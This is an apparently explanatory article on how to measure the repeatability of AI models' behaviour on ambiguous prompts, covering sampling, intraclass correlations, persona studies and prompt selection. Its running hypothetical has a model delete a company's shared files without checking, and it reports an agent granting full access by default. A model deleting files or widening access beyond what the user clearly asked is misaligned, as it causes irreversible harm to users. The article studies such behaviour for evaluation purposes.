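# Test-retest and cross-instance consistency of AI behavioural evaluations on ambiguous prompts

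## What repeatability means for an AI model

Test-retest consistency is the degree to which an AI language model responds the same way to a repeated prompt. Cross-instance consistency is the degree to which separate copies of one model, each in its own conversation, respond alike. Both matter when testing AI models because a single response can mislead, especially when the prompt has more than one sensible reading. For example, an office worker might connect a model to the company's files and type "clean up the old reports in the shared folder", and the model might delete eleven files. If a colleague restores them and types the same words in a new conversation, the model might instead ask which reports the user means.

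The instruction is an ambiguous prompt because its wording, the facts and the rules in force leave more than one response defensible. "Old" could mean last year's reports or superseded drafts. It is also unclear whether a backup exists and whether the worker has the right to delete what colleagues wrote.

The first run shows that the model can delete files on this instruction without checking, and the second shows that it can ask first. The person deciding whether to connect it to the company's files usually wants to know how often it does each, which these two runs can't establish. Suppose the model asks in 70% of runs. This is its response rate, the probability that it shows a given behaviour on a given prompt under stated settings. Three in ten testers who try the prompt once will report a model that deletes without asking, and the other seven will report a careful one. Trying twice helps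 less than one might hope, because the two runs often agree by chance. The model asks both times with probability 0.49 and deletes without asking both times with probability 0.09, so the runs agree in 58% of two-run tests, and about one in six of those tests agrees on the rarer response.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often switch between refusing a harmful request and complying with it when only the random seed or sampling settings change. Many safety benchmarks still use a single response to represent a model's behaviour on each prompt.

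### How a model produces a response

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, after the text "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and picks again. If the first word is "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77, so the model produces "all the" about one time in three (0.44 × 0.77). Models use tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the procedure is the same.

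Both responses to the folder instruction come out of this procedure. One response might open with the word "Which". Another might open with the text of a delete command, which the software around the model then carries out. Each new token depends on the tokens already drawn, so once a question has begun, the rest of the question tends to follow. A small difference in luck near the start can end in an intact folder or an emptied one. (A setting called temperature governs how widely the draws scatter, and differences in hardware can tip a close choice.)

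The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In testing, a model means one fixed set of weights in one named version. The context is all the text the model is working from: the user's prompt, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, files the model has opened, and its own output so far.

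One model serves many people at once, so testers need a word for each separate use of it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which part of such a system could count as a mind, distinguishes the model from a physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). Hardware is a poor unit for testing, since one chip can process many conversations in parallel and one conversation can move between data centres. "Instance" here therefore means a virtual instance, which is a single conversation or process with its own context. A run is one response, or one complete attempt at a task, from a given prompt.

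Testers normally open a new instance for every run. If they repeated the question within the same conversation, the first answer would be part of the context for the second, and Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that agreement between the two answers can be a by-product of the conversation's coherence. Beckmann and Butlin note that some services route a single conversation between a standard model and a reasoning model, so a tester who believes they have two runs of one model may have one run of each.

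A behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do rather than how well it can do it. Finding every report older than a year is a matter of capability, and a run that misses some has made a mistake. A behavioural evaluation might instead record whether the model checks before deleting the reports. If the prompt is ambiguous, neither choice is necessarily a mistake, so a tester cannot treat variation between runs as errors around a correct answer.

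### Reliability, validity and the retest

AI evaluators have borrowed the terms "reliability" and "validity" from psychology. A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result, and valid if the result supports the interpretation someone puts on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Lin describes a thermometer too inconsistent to diagnose a fever, which reads 98.6, 103.2 and 95.1°F for the same healthy person.

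Poor reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a test score and whatever the score ought to predict cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, even if the thing it ought to predict is measured perfectly. High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. If another model asks a question in every one of 200 runs of the folder prompt, a tester cannot conclude from this result that it is careful about irreversible actions, because it might ask a question before every task, including a request to list the files.

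The standard way to check a test's reliability in people is to give the same people the test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) did this with a 100-item personality questionnaire, which 416 people completed twice, about 13 days apart. The median correlation was .88 for the six broad traits, .81 for their narrower facets and .65 for single items. These correlations show whether people keep their standing relative to one another, not whether each person's answers stay the same.

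The gap of about two weeks is a compromise. *We need more replication research* gives the general rule that the interval should be long enough for memory and practice effects to fade, but too short for the respondent to change. Over many months, a low correlation could mean that the questionnaire is poor or that the people have changed, and the data would not show which.

Henry and colleagues also recommend replacing items with particularly low retest correlations where possible. They suggest that such items either concern matters on which respondents disagree with themselves or are ambiguous. A behavioural evaluation built on ambiguous prompts has reason to keep such items, because the ambiguity is deliberate and the spread of responses is part of what the tester wants to measure.

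### Where the analogy with people holds and where it breaks

The basic logic carries over to models. If responses vary when a tester keeps the prompt and conditions fixed, the variation must come from something other than the prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab calls run-to-run sampling the closest analogue of classical test-retest error.

Most of the practical problems with retesting people disappear, though. People remember the first sitting, and their scores tend to rise on the second. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* cites several studies in which the size of the gain depended on the interval between sittings. A fresh instance has no earlier sitting to remember and does not tire, and a tester can give the folder prompt to a thousand fresh instances within an hour. Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*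 that a retest in people checks whether a trait is stable over time, while a retest of a model that retains nothing between sessions describes the spread of responses to a given input. Waiting two weeks between runs adds nothing unless the system has changed.

The model itself sometimes changes between tests. Companies can update a model without announcing it, and Lin's later review says that evidence of reliability expires with each new version. Doing 100 runs today and 100 more in three months can therefore show a change over time that 200 runs today cannot. If the asking rate falls from 70% to 40% over that period, a tester can rule out fatigue and fading memory and look for new weights or a change in the surrounding software.

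Testers also have to make sure that the memory is absent. Consumer chat products may carry over notes from earlier conversations or add a user's saved instructions, so Lin recommends testing through the API, which lets a program query a model directly. The protocol in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) disables memory wherever the provider supports this and gives the model nothing from previous runs. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the thinking version of GPT 5.4 had lower test-retest reliability through the chat interface than through the API on all nine benchmarks, although the gap on two of them was within the range of chance. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, reliability fell from 95.9 through the API to 77.5 through the chat interface. These results don't establish that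 memory caused the difference, since a chat product can differ from the API in other ways too.

Classical test theory assumes that a person has a true score and treats variation around it as error, which testers want to average out. But the folder model has no single true answer. Random sampling is part of how it works, and its 70% rate of asking is a property of the model. Averaging over many runs gives a better estimate of that rate, but the office worker gets only one run.

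Henry and colleagues tested 416 different people, whereas a thousand runs of one model are closer to one subject answering a thousand times. Lin lists treating runs as separate test-takers among the threats to sound inference, because it makes confidence intervals look narrower than they should.

### Four comparisons

Calling a model "consistent" means little unless the reader knows what was compared. The table lists the four usual comparisons, with invented results for the folder prompt.

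| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Runs in which the model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | Model, wording, context | Only the random draws | 70 of 100, then 72 of 100 |
| The same question reworded | Model, context, meaning | Wording: "clean up the shared folder's old reports" | 45 of 100 |
| Another instance in a different context | Model, wording | Earlier in the conversation, the user complained about needless questions | 20 of 100 |
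| Another model | Wording, context | Weights | 95 of 100 |

This model passes the plain repeat test if the tester compares rates, although single answers still disagree often, as the two-run arithmetic showed. It fails when the word order changes, which should make no difference. The drop to 20 in the third row is harder to judge, because a user's complaint about questions is a fair reason to ask fewer of them. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They regard consistency under trivial changes as generally desirable, but think its value under larger changes depends on whether the new situation calls for a different response.

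In their experiments, real models passed one comparison and failed another. They offered each model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of 20 credits or nothing, raised the sure payment in steps from 5 to 15, and repeated each choice 50 times. They then estimated the sure amount at which the model switched away from the gamble. For Claude Opus 5, that switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 credits under plain repetition, but it moved by 1.46 credits depending on whether the model saw the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. The accompanying text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the figures are spreads, so larger ones mean less stability. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers barely changed under repetition or rewording. But when the researchers offered gambles in dollars and raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, it went from being risk-neutral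 to accepting a sure payment about 8% below the gamble's average payoff.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the small gamble consistently, but it may not do so on prompts like the folder instruction. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give stable answers to such gambles because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is phrased. They compared two kinds of realistic scenario. When the prompt spelled out a mechanical consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing, changes to the prompt shifted the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When nothing in the prompt settled whether to maximise a quantity or hold back, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. They tentatively conclude that stability depends on whether the scenario leaves a single rule to follow. The comparison covers only three cases of each kind, but if this explanation is right,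 testers should most expect wording to matter when prompts are ambiguous.

A model's scores can hold steady across repeated tests and still shift when the context changes. In work that Lin reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a standard personality inventory were stable over about four months of fortnightly testing, which spanned two versions of the model. But the scores shifted when prompts assigned the model a character to play.

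Finally, different models can each give a well-defined answer and still disagree. When Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the credits in a similar gamble would go to a human, Opus 5 switched to the sure payment at about 8 credits and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 9.5, with uncertainty ranges that do not overlap. More runs of either model would have made its own figure more precise without helping a tester predict the other's.

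## Stability within one model and stability of differences between models

How to measure the stability of a behavioural evaluation depends on whether the evaluation is meant to describe one model or compare several. A company that has already connected a model to its files needs to know how often that model asks before deleting, and whether the rate will be the same next month. A buyer comparing three models needs to know whether the one that asked most often in the first test would do so again. Both can use the same runs, but the statistics they need are different and can give opposite impressions of how stable the results are.

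### Level, order and profile

Psychologists call each thing they measure a subject. It is usually a person, but in an AI evaluation it might be a model. Within-subject stability is how little one subject's responses or profile change across repeats or conditions. Between-subject stability is how well the differences or ranking among subjects hold across repeats or conditions. Researchers call it rank-order stability when they measure it by correlating the subjects' order on two occasions. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average.

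Suppose a tester gives the folder prompt to two groups of three models and repeats the test three months later, with these rates of asking:

| Group | First test | Second test | Group average | Change in each model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | 60, 61, 62% | 62, 61, 60% | 61%, then 61% | +2, 0, −2 points | −1 |
| Spread out | 20, 50, 80% | 40, 70, 100% | 50%, then 70% | +20 points each | 1 |

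In the close group, no model's rate changed by more than two points, which hardly matters to a company using any one of them. But the models' ranking reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. The reversal may be sampling error. With 100 runs per model, a rate of 61% has a standard error of about 5 points, and reducing that to one point would take roughly 2,400 runs per model.

In the spread-out group, the order of the models and the gaps between them stayed the same, so the correlation is perfect. But the first model's rate of deleting without asking fell from 80% of runs to 60%. A correlation compares each model's score with the average score in the same test, so a shift that all the models share does not affect it.

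One model can also have a profile of several scores, and ipsative stability is how well those scores keep their order. Say the folder model asks in 70% of runs before deleting reports, in 40% before emailing a client and in 10% before renaming a file. After a user complains about needless questions, the rates fall to 40%, 20% and 5%. Ipsative stability is perfect because the order is unchanged, but the share of runs in which the model deletes reports without asking has doubled from 30% to 60%.

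In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models fill in workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, using both Lithuanian and English versions for 30 of the employees. The models' average answers to the 68 items correlated at 0.889 between the languages, so items that drew high answers in one language mostly did so in the other. But the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 scale points between the languages, about five times the difference between two repeats in one language. The correlation may also somewhat overstate the models' consistency, because the battery mixes five-point and seven-point scales, and items on the longer scale can draw higher numbers in any language.

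### The intraclass correlation

Reliability studies often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between the things measured. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest case it has two parts:

ICC = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + noise variance)

An ICC near 1 means that almost all the spread in the scores comes from lasting differences between subjects, and an ICC near 0 means that almost all of it is noise. (When prompts and wordings vary too, the total divides into more parts.)

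A 70% rate of asking, estimated from 21 runs, has a noise variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 21, or 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The noise changes a little with the rate, but we can treat it as equal for all the models. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 30 points (a variance of 0.09), the ICC is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90. If their standard deviation is 5 points (a variance of 0.0025), the ICC is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.20.

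Each model is equally repeatable in both cases. The ICC fell in the second because the models are more alike. Returning it to 0.90 would take 756 runs per model instead of 21.

The choice of ICC version matters when all the subjects shift together. A consistency ICC excludes the shared shift, while an absolute-agreement ICC adds the variance between the test occasions to the denominator, so the shift lowers the result. In the spread-out group, the models average 30, 60 and 90% over the two tests, a variance of 900 (in squared percentage points). The tests average 50 and 70%, a variance of 200. Every model moved by exactly 20 points, so there is no leftover noise. The consistency ICC is therefore 900 / 900, or 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 900 / (900 + 200), or about 0.82.

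Even an ICC of 0.82 looks reassuring, although each model moved by 20 points. If the models had started at 45, 50 and 55% and risen by the same amount, the variance between them would have been 25 and the absolute-agreement ICC would have been 25 / 225, or about 0.11. An absolute-agreement ICC therefore still compares the size of the change with the differences among the models. For the company with only one model, the 20-point change itself is more useful.

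Researchers often use a one-way ICC, or ICC(1), for repeats that have no meaningful order, such as 20 fresh runs of one prompt. ICC(1) counts any shared shift as noise, and its value in the spread-out group is 0.80.

Readers also need to know whether an ICC describes a single measurement or the average of several. The average has a higher ICC because averaging k measurements divides the noise variance by k. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), three psychology students rated questionnaire items for how much each one concerned a person's inner life. The ICC was 0.70 for a single rater, ICC(3,1), and 0.875 for the average of all three, ICC(3,3). Reporting only the higher figure would overstate the reliability of one student's ratings. Similarly, reporting only the ICC of a 20-run average would overstate the reliability of a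 model evaluation when users will see one run.

### Prompts that every model answers alike

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down, which makes the effect easy to reproduce with a small group. Hedge, Powell and Sumner argued in *The reliability paradox* (2018) that this uniformity also makes such tasks poor at ranking people. If everyone slows down by a similar amount, the variance between subjects is small, and ordinary noise is enough to change their ranking at the retest.

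Behavioural evaluations can have the same problem. If six models all ask about the folder in 93 to 97% of runs, the prompt gives good evidence that these models usually ask, but poor evidence about which is the most careful. A tester who drops the prompt because of its low ICC would lose the evidence that the models usually ask.

The ICC can be high even when a model's behaviour is hard to predict from one run to the next. Suppose three models ask a clarifying question in 20%, 50% and 80% of runs, and a tester estimates each rate from 1,000 runs. The sampling error is tiny compared with the differences between the rates, so the ICC is close to 1. But a user of the middle model still has a 50% chance of getting a question in any given run.

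The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued more broadly against using group data to draw conclusions about individuals. He held that differences among people show the same pattern as variation within one person over time only if everyone follows the same process and that process stays the same. There is little reason to assume that either condition holds for AI models.

Suppose that across 50 models, those that write longer plans before acting also ask more questions, because some developers train for both habits. Within one model, longer plans could instead go with fewer questions. In the runs with the longest plans, the model might work out for itself which reports are old and delete them without asking. A company that told this model to write longer plans so that it would ask more questions would then get fewer. Detecting this would require repeated runs of that model.

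### What counts as a subject

The subjects in these examples have all been models, but researchers differ in what they count as a subject. Some treat one model as one individual. Others have a model play many personas and treat the personas as a population. Still others treat a set of different models as the population. Because correlations and ICCs depend on the spread between subjects, "stability" can refer to quite different findings in two studies.

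Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, studied models both as individuals and as populations of personas. They tested 21 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Newer systems have since replaced these, so the scores are of historical interest, but the design still clearly illustrates the two kinds of stability.

Each model held a short conversation with a second instance of itself, which played a human user. The topic was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the researchers inserted an item from a 40-item questionnaire about ten personal values, such as tradition, benevolence and power. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another. They correlated the results for every pair of topics and averaged the correlations.

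To test rank-order stability, the researchers had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real people. Stability here means that if Gandalf scores above another character on benevolence after a chat about chess, he also does so after a chat about poetry. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached an average correlation of 0.43 when playing the fictional characters and 0.50 when playing the real people. To test ipsative stability, the researchers gave the models no persona and checked whether the ten values kept their order from topic to topic. The same model reached 0.84.

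For comparison, Kovač and colleagues used two long-term studies of people, in which rank-order stability was 0.57 between ages 10 and 12 and 0.66 between ages 20 and 28. None of the models playing personas reached 0.57, even though the people were tested years apart and the models were only given a different topic. However, every comparison was between two different topics, so the low correlations could reflect ordinary variation between runs as well as the change of topic.

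The 0.84 depends on how far apart the model's ten values are, and the 0.43 on how far apart the characters are, so the two figures do not show that a model is twice as stable on its own as it is in character. Longer conversations, in which Mixtral played the fictional characters throughout, gave a more informative comparison. Its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues attribute this to all the characters drifting towards a similar profile, and a further analysis supported this explanation. Each character's values kept roughly the same order, but the differences between characters shrank, which reduced the variance that a stable ranking needs.

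Actions were not reliably more stable than questionnaire answers. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 when the characters decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and 0.68 when models playing real people allotted time to religious practice. So the choice of task can matter as much as the choice of model, and a tester cannot assume that a stable questionnaire score will carry over to what a model does with someone's files.

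### How much of the ICC comes from the personas

Two studies that compare models with people seem to disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, treated models as individual participants and found that their personality scores varied significantly more across repeated tests than people's did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė concluded that most of their models were at least as reliable on retest as a real respondent. The studies used different models, questionnaires and subjects, and the difference in subjects alone could produce much of the disagreement.

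Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė based their retest on the profiles of 30 real employees. Each profile listed the person's age, education, job and similar details, plus two ratings, one of how much change the organisation was going through and one of how relevant that change was to them. The models answered the full questionnaire battery 20 times for every profile, with a new random seed each time. Complete sets of repeats were available for 21 to 30 profiles, depending on the model. The ICC(1), averaged over the scales, ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. For 23 of 31 models, it was at least 0.78, a figure pooled from published retests of people.

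The subjects in this calculation are the personas, so the variance between subjects reflects differences that the tester wrote into the prompt. A high ICC therefore shows that a model gives similar answers each time it gets the same persona description and different answers to different descriptions. Without personas, all 600 runs would use the same prompt and there would be no lasting differences between subjects, so the ICC would be close to zero even for a model whose answers hardly varied.

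A worked example in the study allows a rough check of how much the personas contribute. The item was "I don't like changes", on a five-point scale. For a given persona, answers varied over the 20 repeats with an average standard deviation of 0.21 points. The personas' mean answers had a standard deviation of 0.55. Squaring both gives an ICC of about 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.044), or 0.87. If the persona means had a standard deviation of only 0.07 and the noise stayed the same, the ICC would be about 0.10. (Both are approximations, since the inputs are averages over the models and the published ICCs concern whole scales.)

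GPT-5.4-mini's answers to this item had a standard deviation of 0.07. It gave the same answer in 552 of 560 runs, making it one of the most predictable models in the study on this item, yet its overall ICC of 0.67 was among the lowest. One item cannot explain a score for the whole battery, but the contrast shows why a low ICC need not mean erratic answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also correlated the repeats with one another across all 68 items, which comes closer to an ipsative measure. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.88 versus 0.85), even though its ICC was much lower (0.67 versus 0.91).

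The differences between personas also poorly predicted the differences between the real employees. On the item about disliking change, the models' average answer for a persona correlated at only 0.05 with that employee's actual answer. It correlated at −0.72 with the employee's rating of how relevant the changes were, whereas the employees' own answers correlated with that rating at only −0.14. The models seem to have applied a simple rule to this one line of the profile, that someone for whom the changes matter little must dislike change. For Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation with that line was −0.94, and its overall ICC was 0.89. Applying such a rule consistently can produce a high ICC even when the answers don't resemble the employee's.

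This biases the comparison with human retests in the models' favour, because people retaking a questionnaire have no written description of themselves to consult. The retest also used only the full profiles, so it cannot show how repeatable the models' answers are without them. To measure a model's own tendency, a tester would need to repeat the prompt with no persona and report the spread of answers directly.

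### Fifty models as a population

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, and asked for a single number in reply. They left the temperature at its default of 1.0, so the answers included ordinary sampling variation. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores, so models that scored high on one questionnaire tended to differ from the rest in a predictable direction on many others. They link this component partly to how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly to how much it tends to give socially approved answers. By Molenaar's argument, the component need not describe how one model's answers vary from run to run.

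The study wasn't mainly about retesting, but three items from two anxiety questionnaires happened to appear twice with identical prompts, giving 139 usable pairs of answers. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of pairs. With the items on a common scale, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.550. The match rate concerns stability within one model, while the correlation concerns whether models kept their places relative to one another. Both figures are based on only three items. The match rate also includes agreement that would occur by chance on a four-point scale, especially if most models favour the same answer.

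A separate set of 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items within each questionnaire. The two averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models.

The reliabilities of 0.550 for single items and 0.915 for averages over 35 items come from different items, and the second set also appeared under different questionnaire instructions, so the gap may not be due to averaging alone. Averaging could still account for a gap of this size if a model's answers to different items are related. If they were unrelated, the averages would repeat no better than single items. With a repeat correlation of 0.55 for each item, the averages reach 0.915 if different items correlate with one another at about 0.13. Such a weak correlation is quite plausible in a study that found one component common to so many questionnaires.

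The same reasoning applies to a test of 35 ambiguous prompts. If models that ask about the folder are even slightly more likely to ask about other unclear instructions, the average across prompts could reliably rank models by how much they ask in general. It would be a much weaker measure of how each model responds to the folder prompt. A company that cares about deletions should run the folder prompt many times on its own model, in separate instances.

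The reliability of a ranking also depends on which models are compared and what instructions they receive. Adding a few very old or very small models can widen the spread and raise the ICC without making any model more repeatable. Instructions can narrow the spread. When Plisiecki and colleagues told models to answer as a typical human would, the typical variance between the models' answers to an item fell by about 61%. Plisiecki and colleagues did not report how much of the fall came from smaller real differences between models and how much from less run-to-run noise. If the noise shrank less than the differences did, the ranking became less reliable, even if each model's own answers were no less stable.

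## Choosing ambiguous prompts and deciding what a consistent answer would be

Repeated runs of the folder prompt show how often the company's model asks a question, but not whether it asks because the instruction is ambiguous. To find that out, a tester needs to know what makes the prompt ambiguous and how the model behaves when the same request is clear. The tester also has to decide what the model ought to do, which people disagree about.

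### Sources of ambiguity

Sometimes a word or reference fits several things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents with instructions about "the old one" or "the stale config" when several objects matched the description. A good response is to look at the candidates and, if more than one fits, name them and ask which one the user means. A model doesn't always need to ask, though. "Who played Annie?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, and a model can give all three.

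In other cases the wording is clear but a fact is missing. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on GPT-4.1 that had to share notes with someone the user did not know well. The instruction did not specify the level of access, and the agent used the default, which was full access. It could have asked, or given view-only access and told the user how to change it.

Values can conflict even when the wording and the facts are clear. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes a scenario in which a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all their money, and you can freeze their account. More detail may not help, because the difficulty is how to weigh the friend's freedom against their welfare. A good response might set out both considerations, or recommend one action and explain why a reasonable person could choose the other.

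Rules can also fail to settle a case. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a scheduling task that prohibits clearly secret material but describes certain profile tools as resources for the submission, so it is unclear whether the agent may use them. The agent could finish the work that doesn't depend on those tools and ask the person responsible for the rule about the rest.

The folder prompt combines an unclear word ("old"), a missing fact (whether a backup exists) and possibly an unsettled rule (on deleting colleagues' work). If the model's responses vary, the tester can only find out which of these causes the variation by clearing them up one at a time.

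The source of the ambiguity also affects what goes wrong. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one fully specified and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), with three runs per setting. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than in the fully specified version, partly because some agents stopped to ask and received no reply. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73.0 points, so a tester who recorded only completion would have missed nearly all of the effect.

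The 73-point fall needs some care, though, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete rules, including those the prompt left out. An outside observer who had read only what the agent had read might call some of the violations defensible.

### Checking that a prompt is ambiguous

People who write a test prompt know what they meant, so it is hard for them to judge how clear it is to anyone else. A better check is to show the prompt to other people and ask what the model should do. Three annotators are too few, because if opinion is evenly split between two responses, all three will choose the same one a quarter of the time and the prompt will look clear. With ten annotators, this happens for about one in 500 such prompts.

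Even with enough annotators, disagreement is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. An annotator may disagree because they misread the prompt, or all of them may choose the same response while each thinks another would be reasonable. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) makes a related point about moral dilemmas, where individuals hesitate as well as disagree with one another. It therefore helps to ask each annotator which response they would choose and, separately, whether any other response is defensible. The second question is closer to the definition of an ambiguous prompt.

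Before running anything, the tester should also write down the competing readings and the response that each would justify. In the folder prompt, "old" has two meanings, and the user might also want the files archived rather than deleted. If the tester cannot write down a second reading that a sensible user might intend, or a second response that the facts and rules allow, the prompt is probably not ambiguous. AmbigQA, the dataset that Su and Cardie used, lists the readings and their answers for factual questions. The 575 ambiguous questions in their sample expand into 2,460 specific ones, or about 4.3 each.

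Finally, the tester needs a clear version of the prompt as a control, with the same task and only the missing information added. For the folder prompt, it might be "Delete the eleven 2024 reports in the shared folder. I wrote them all and there is a backup." If 70% of runs of the original and 2% of runs of the clear version produce a question, the ambiguity explains most of the questions. If the rate is 70% for both, the model probably tends to confirm deletions even when the prompt is clear.

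Ji and colleagues applied this idea to 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code. For each task, they started with a fully explicit instruction and swapped phrases to produce 31 variants in which the action was less clear, the target was less certain or the possible damage was greater. The files, tools and scoring stayed the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording.

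Su and Cardie's results show how misleading it can be to test models only on ambiguous prompts, without clear ones for comparison. They asked ten models, all now several generations old, to judge whether questions were ambiguous. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80%. But they did noticeably worse on the clear questions, because many tended to call questions ambiguous whether they were or not. For the same reason, a tester should be wary of replacing the human annotators with a model.

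### Choosing prompts because a model varies on them

A tester will overestimate how much a model's responses vary if they run many candidate prompts a few times, keep those on which the responses differ, and then report the variation in those same runs.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts. The model asks a question in half of its runs on 100 of them and in 5% of its runs on the other 900. The tester runs each prompt twice and keeps it if the model asks a question in only one of the two runs. This keeps about 50 of the evenly balanced prompts and also about 86 of the others, because a rare question sometimes appears in one of two runs. The two selection runs differ on every kept prompt, but two new runs would differ on only about 24% of them.

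The remedy is to select prompts with the first runs and estimate the variation only from new ones. This gives the correct disagreement rate of 24% for the chosen prompts, but they are not representative of all 1,000 candidates, on which two runs disagree only about 14% of the time. Testers should therefore report how many candidates they had and how they chose the final prompts.

A comparison between models is also unfair if researchers used one model's answers to select the prompts, even if they then test every model on fresh runs. Prompts that are close calls for model A may not be for model B, so B will tend to look more consistent. Selecting prompts on which human annotators disagree avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on any of the models being compared.

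Removing the results that vary most creates the opposite bias. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, asked 15 models how far they agreed with statements about utilitarian ethics and gave each model two scores. They discarded 5 of the 30 scores as too inconsistent to be informative, using a threshold they chose by looking at a histogram. They disclosed this, and it may be reasonable for describing the preferences of models that have stable ones. But the remaining 25 scores cannot show how consistent the models are in general. The published standard deviations also pool all the statements on a scale, so a model that always strongly agreed with one statement and always strongly disagreed with another would look inconsistent.

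### Confident answers to ambiguous questions

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues compared how 28 models responded to ambiguous and clear moral scenarios. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the scenarios. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 generated 1,142 candidates, each with one action that followed a moral rule such as "do not deceive" and a worse action that broke it. After the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent examples, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable. The researchers kept the 687 scenarios where a majority agreed that one was.

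For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios themselves, ten for each of ten moral rules. An older OpenAI model generated 2,000 more from these examples, and the researchers kept 680 after their own review. They did not ask annotators whether either action in these scenarios was clearly preferable, so the claim that this set is ambiguous rests on their judgement. The two sets also differ in length and in the models that generated them, with the ambiguous descriptions averaging 36 words and the clear ones 15.

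Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to the models in six forms, using three question formats with the two actions in either order. For the ambiguous scenarios, they collected ten responses to each form. This let them separate uncertainty within a form from inconsistency across forms, which an average over all 60 responses would not do. Suppose two models each choose to freeze the gambling friend's account in 30 of the 60 responses. The first chooses it five times out of ten in every form, so it is uncertain but consistent across forms. The second always chooses whichever action comes first, so it is certain within each form but inconsistent across them.

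Scherrer and colleagues measured the uncertainty within each question form using entropy, which is higher when responses are more evenly spread, and averaged it over the six forms. They measured inconsistency by how far the responses to each form differed from the average across all six.

Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had a clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios. Their average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing one action about 80% of the time and the other about 20%. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences gave some of these models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases, though they did not test this. The prompts also told the models never to say they couldn't answer, so a model that would otherwise have declined or asked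 for more information had to choose an action.

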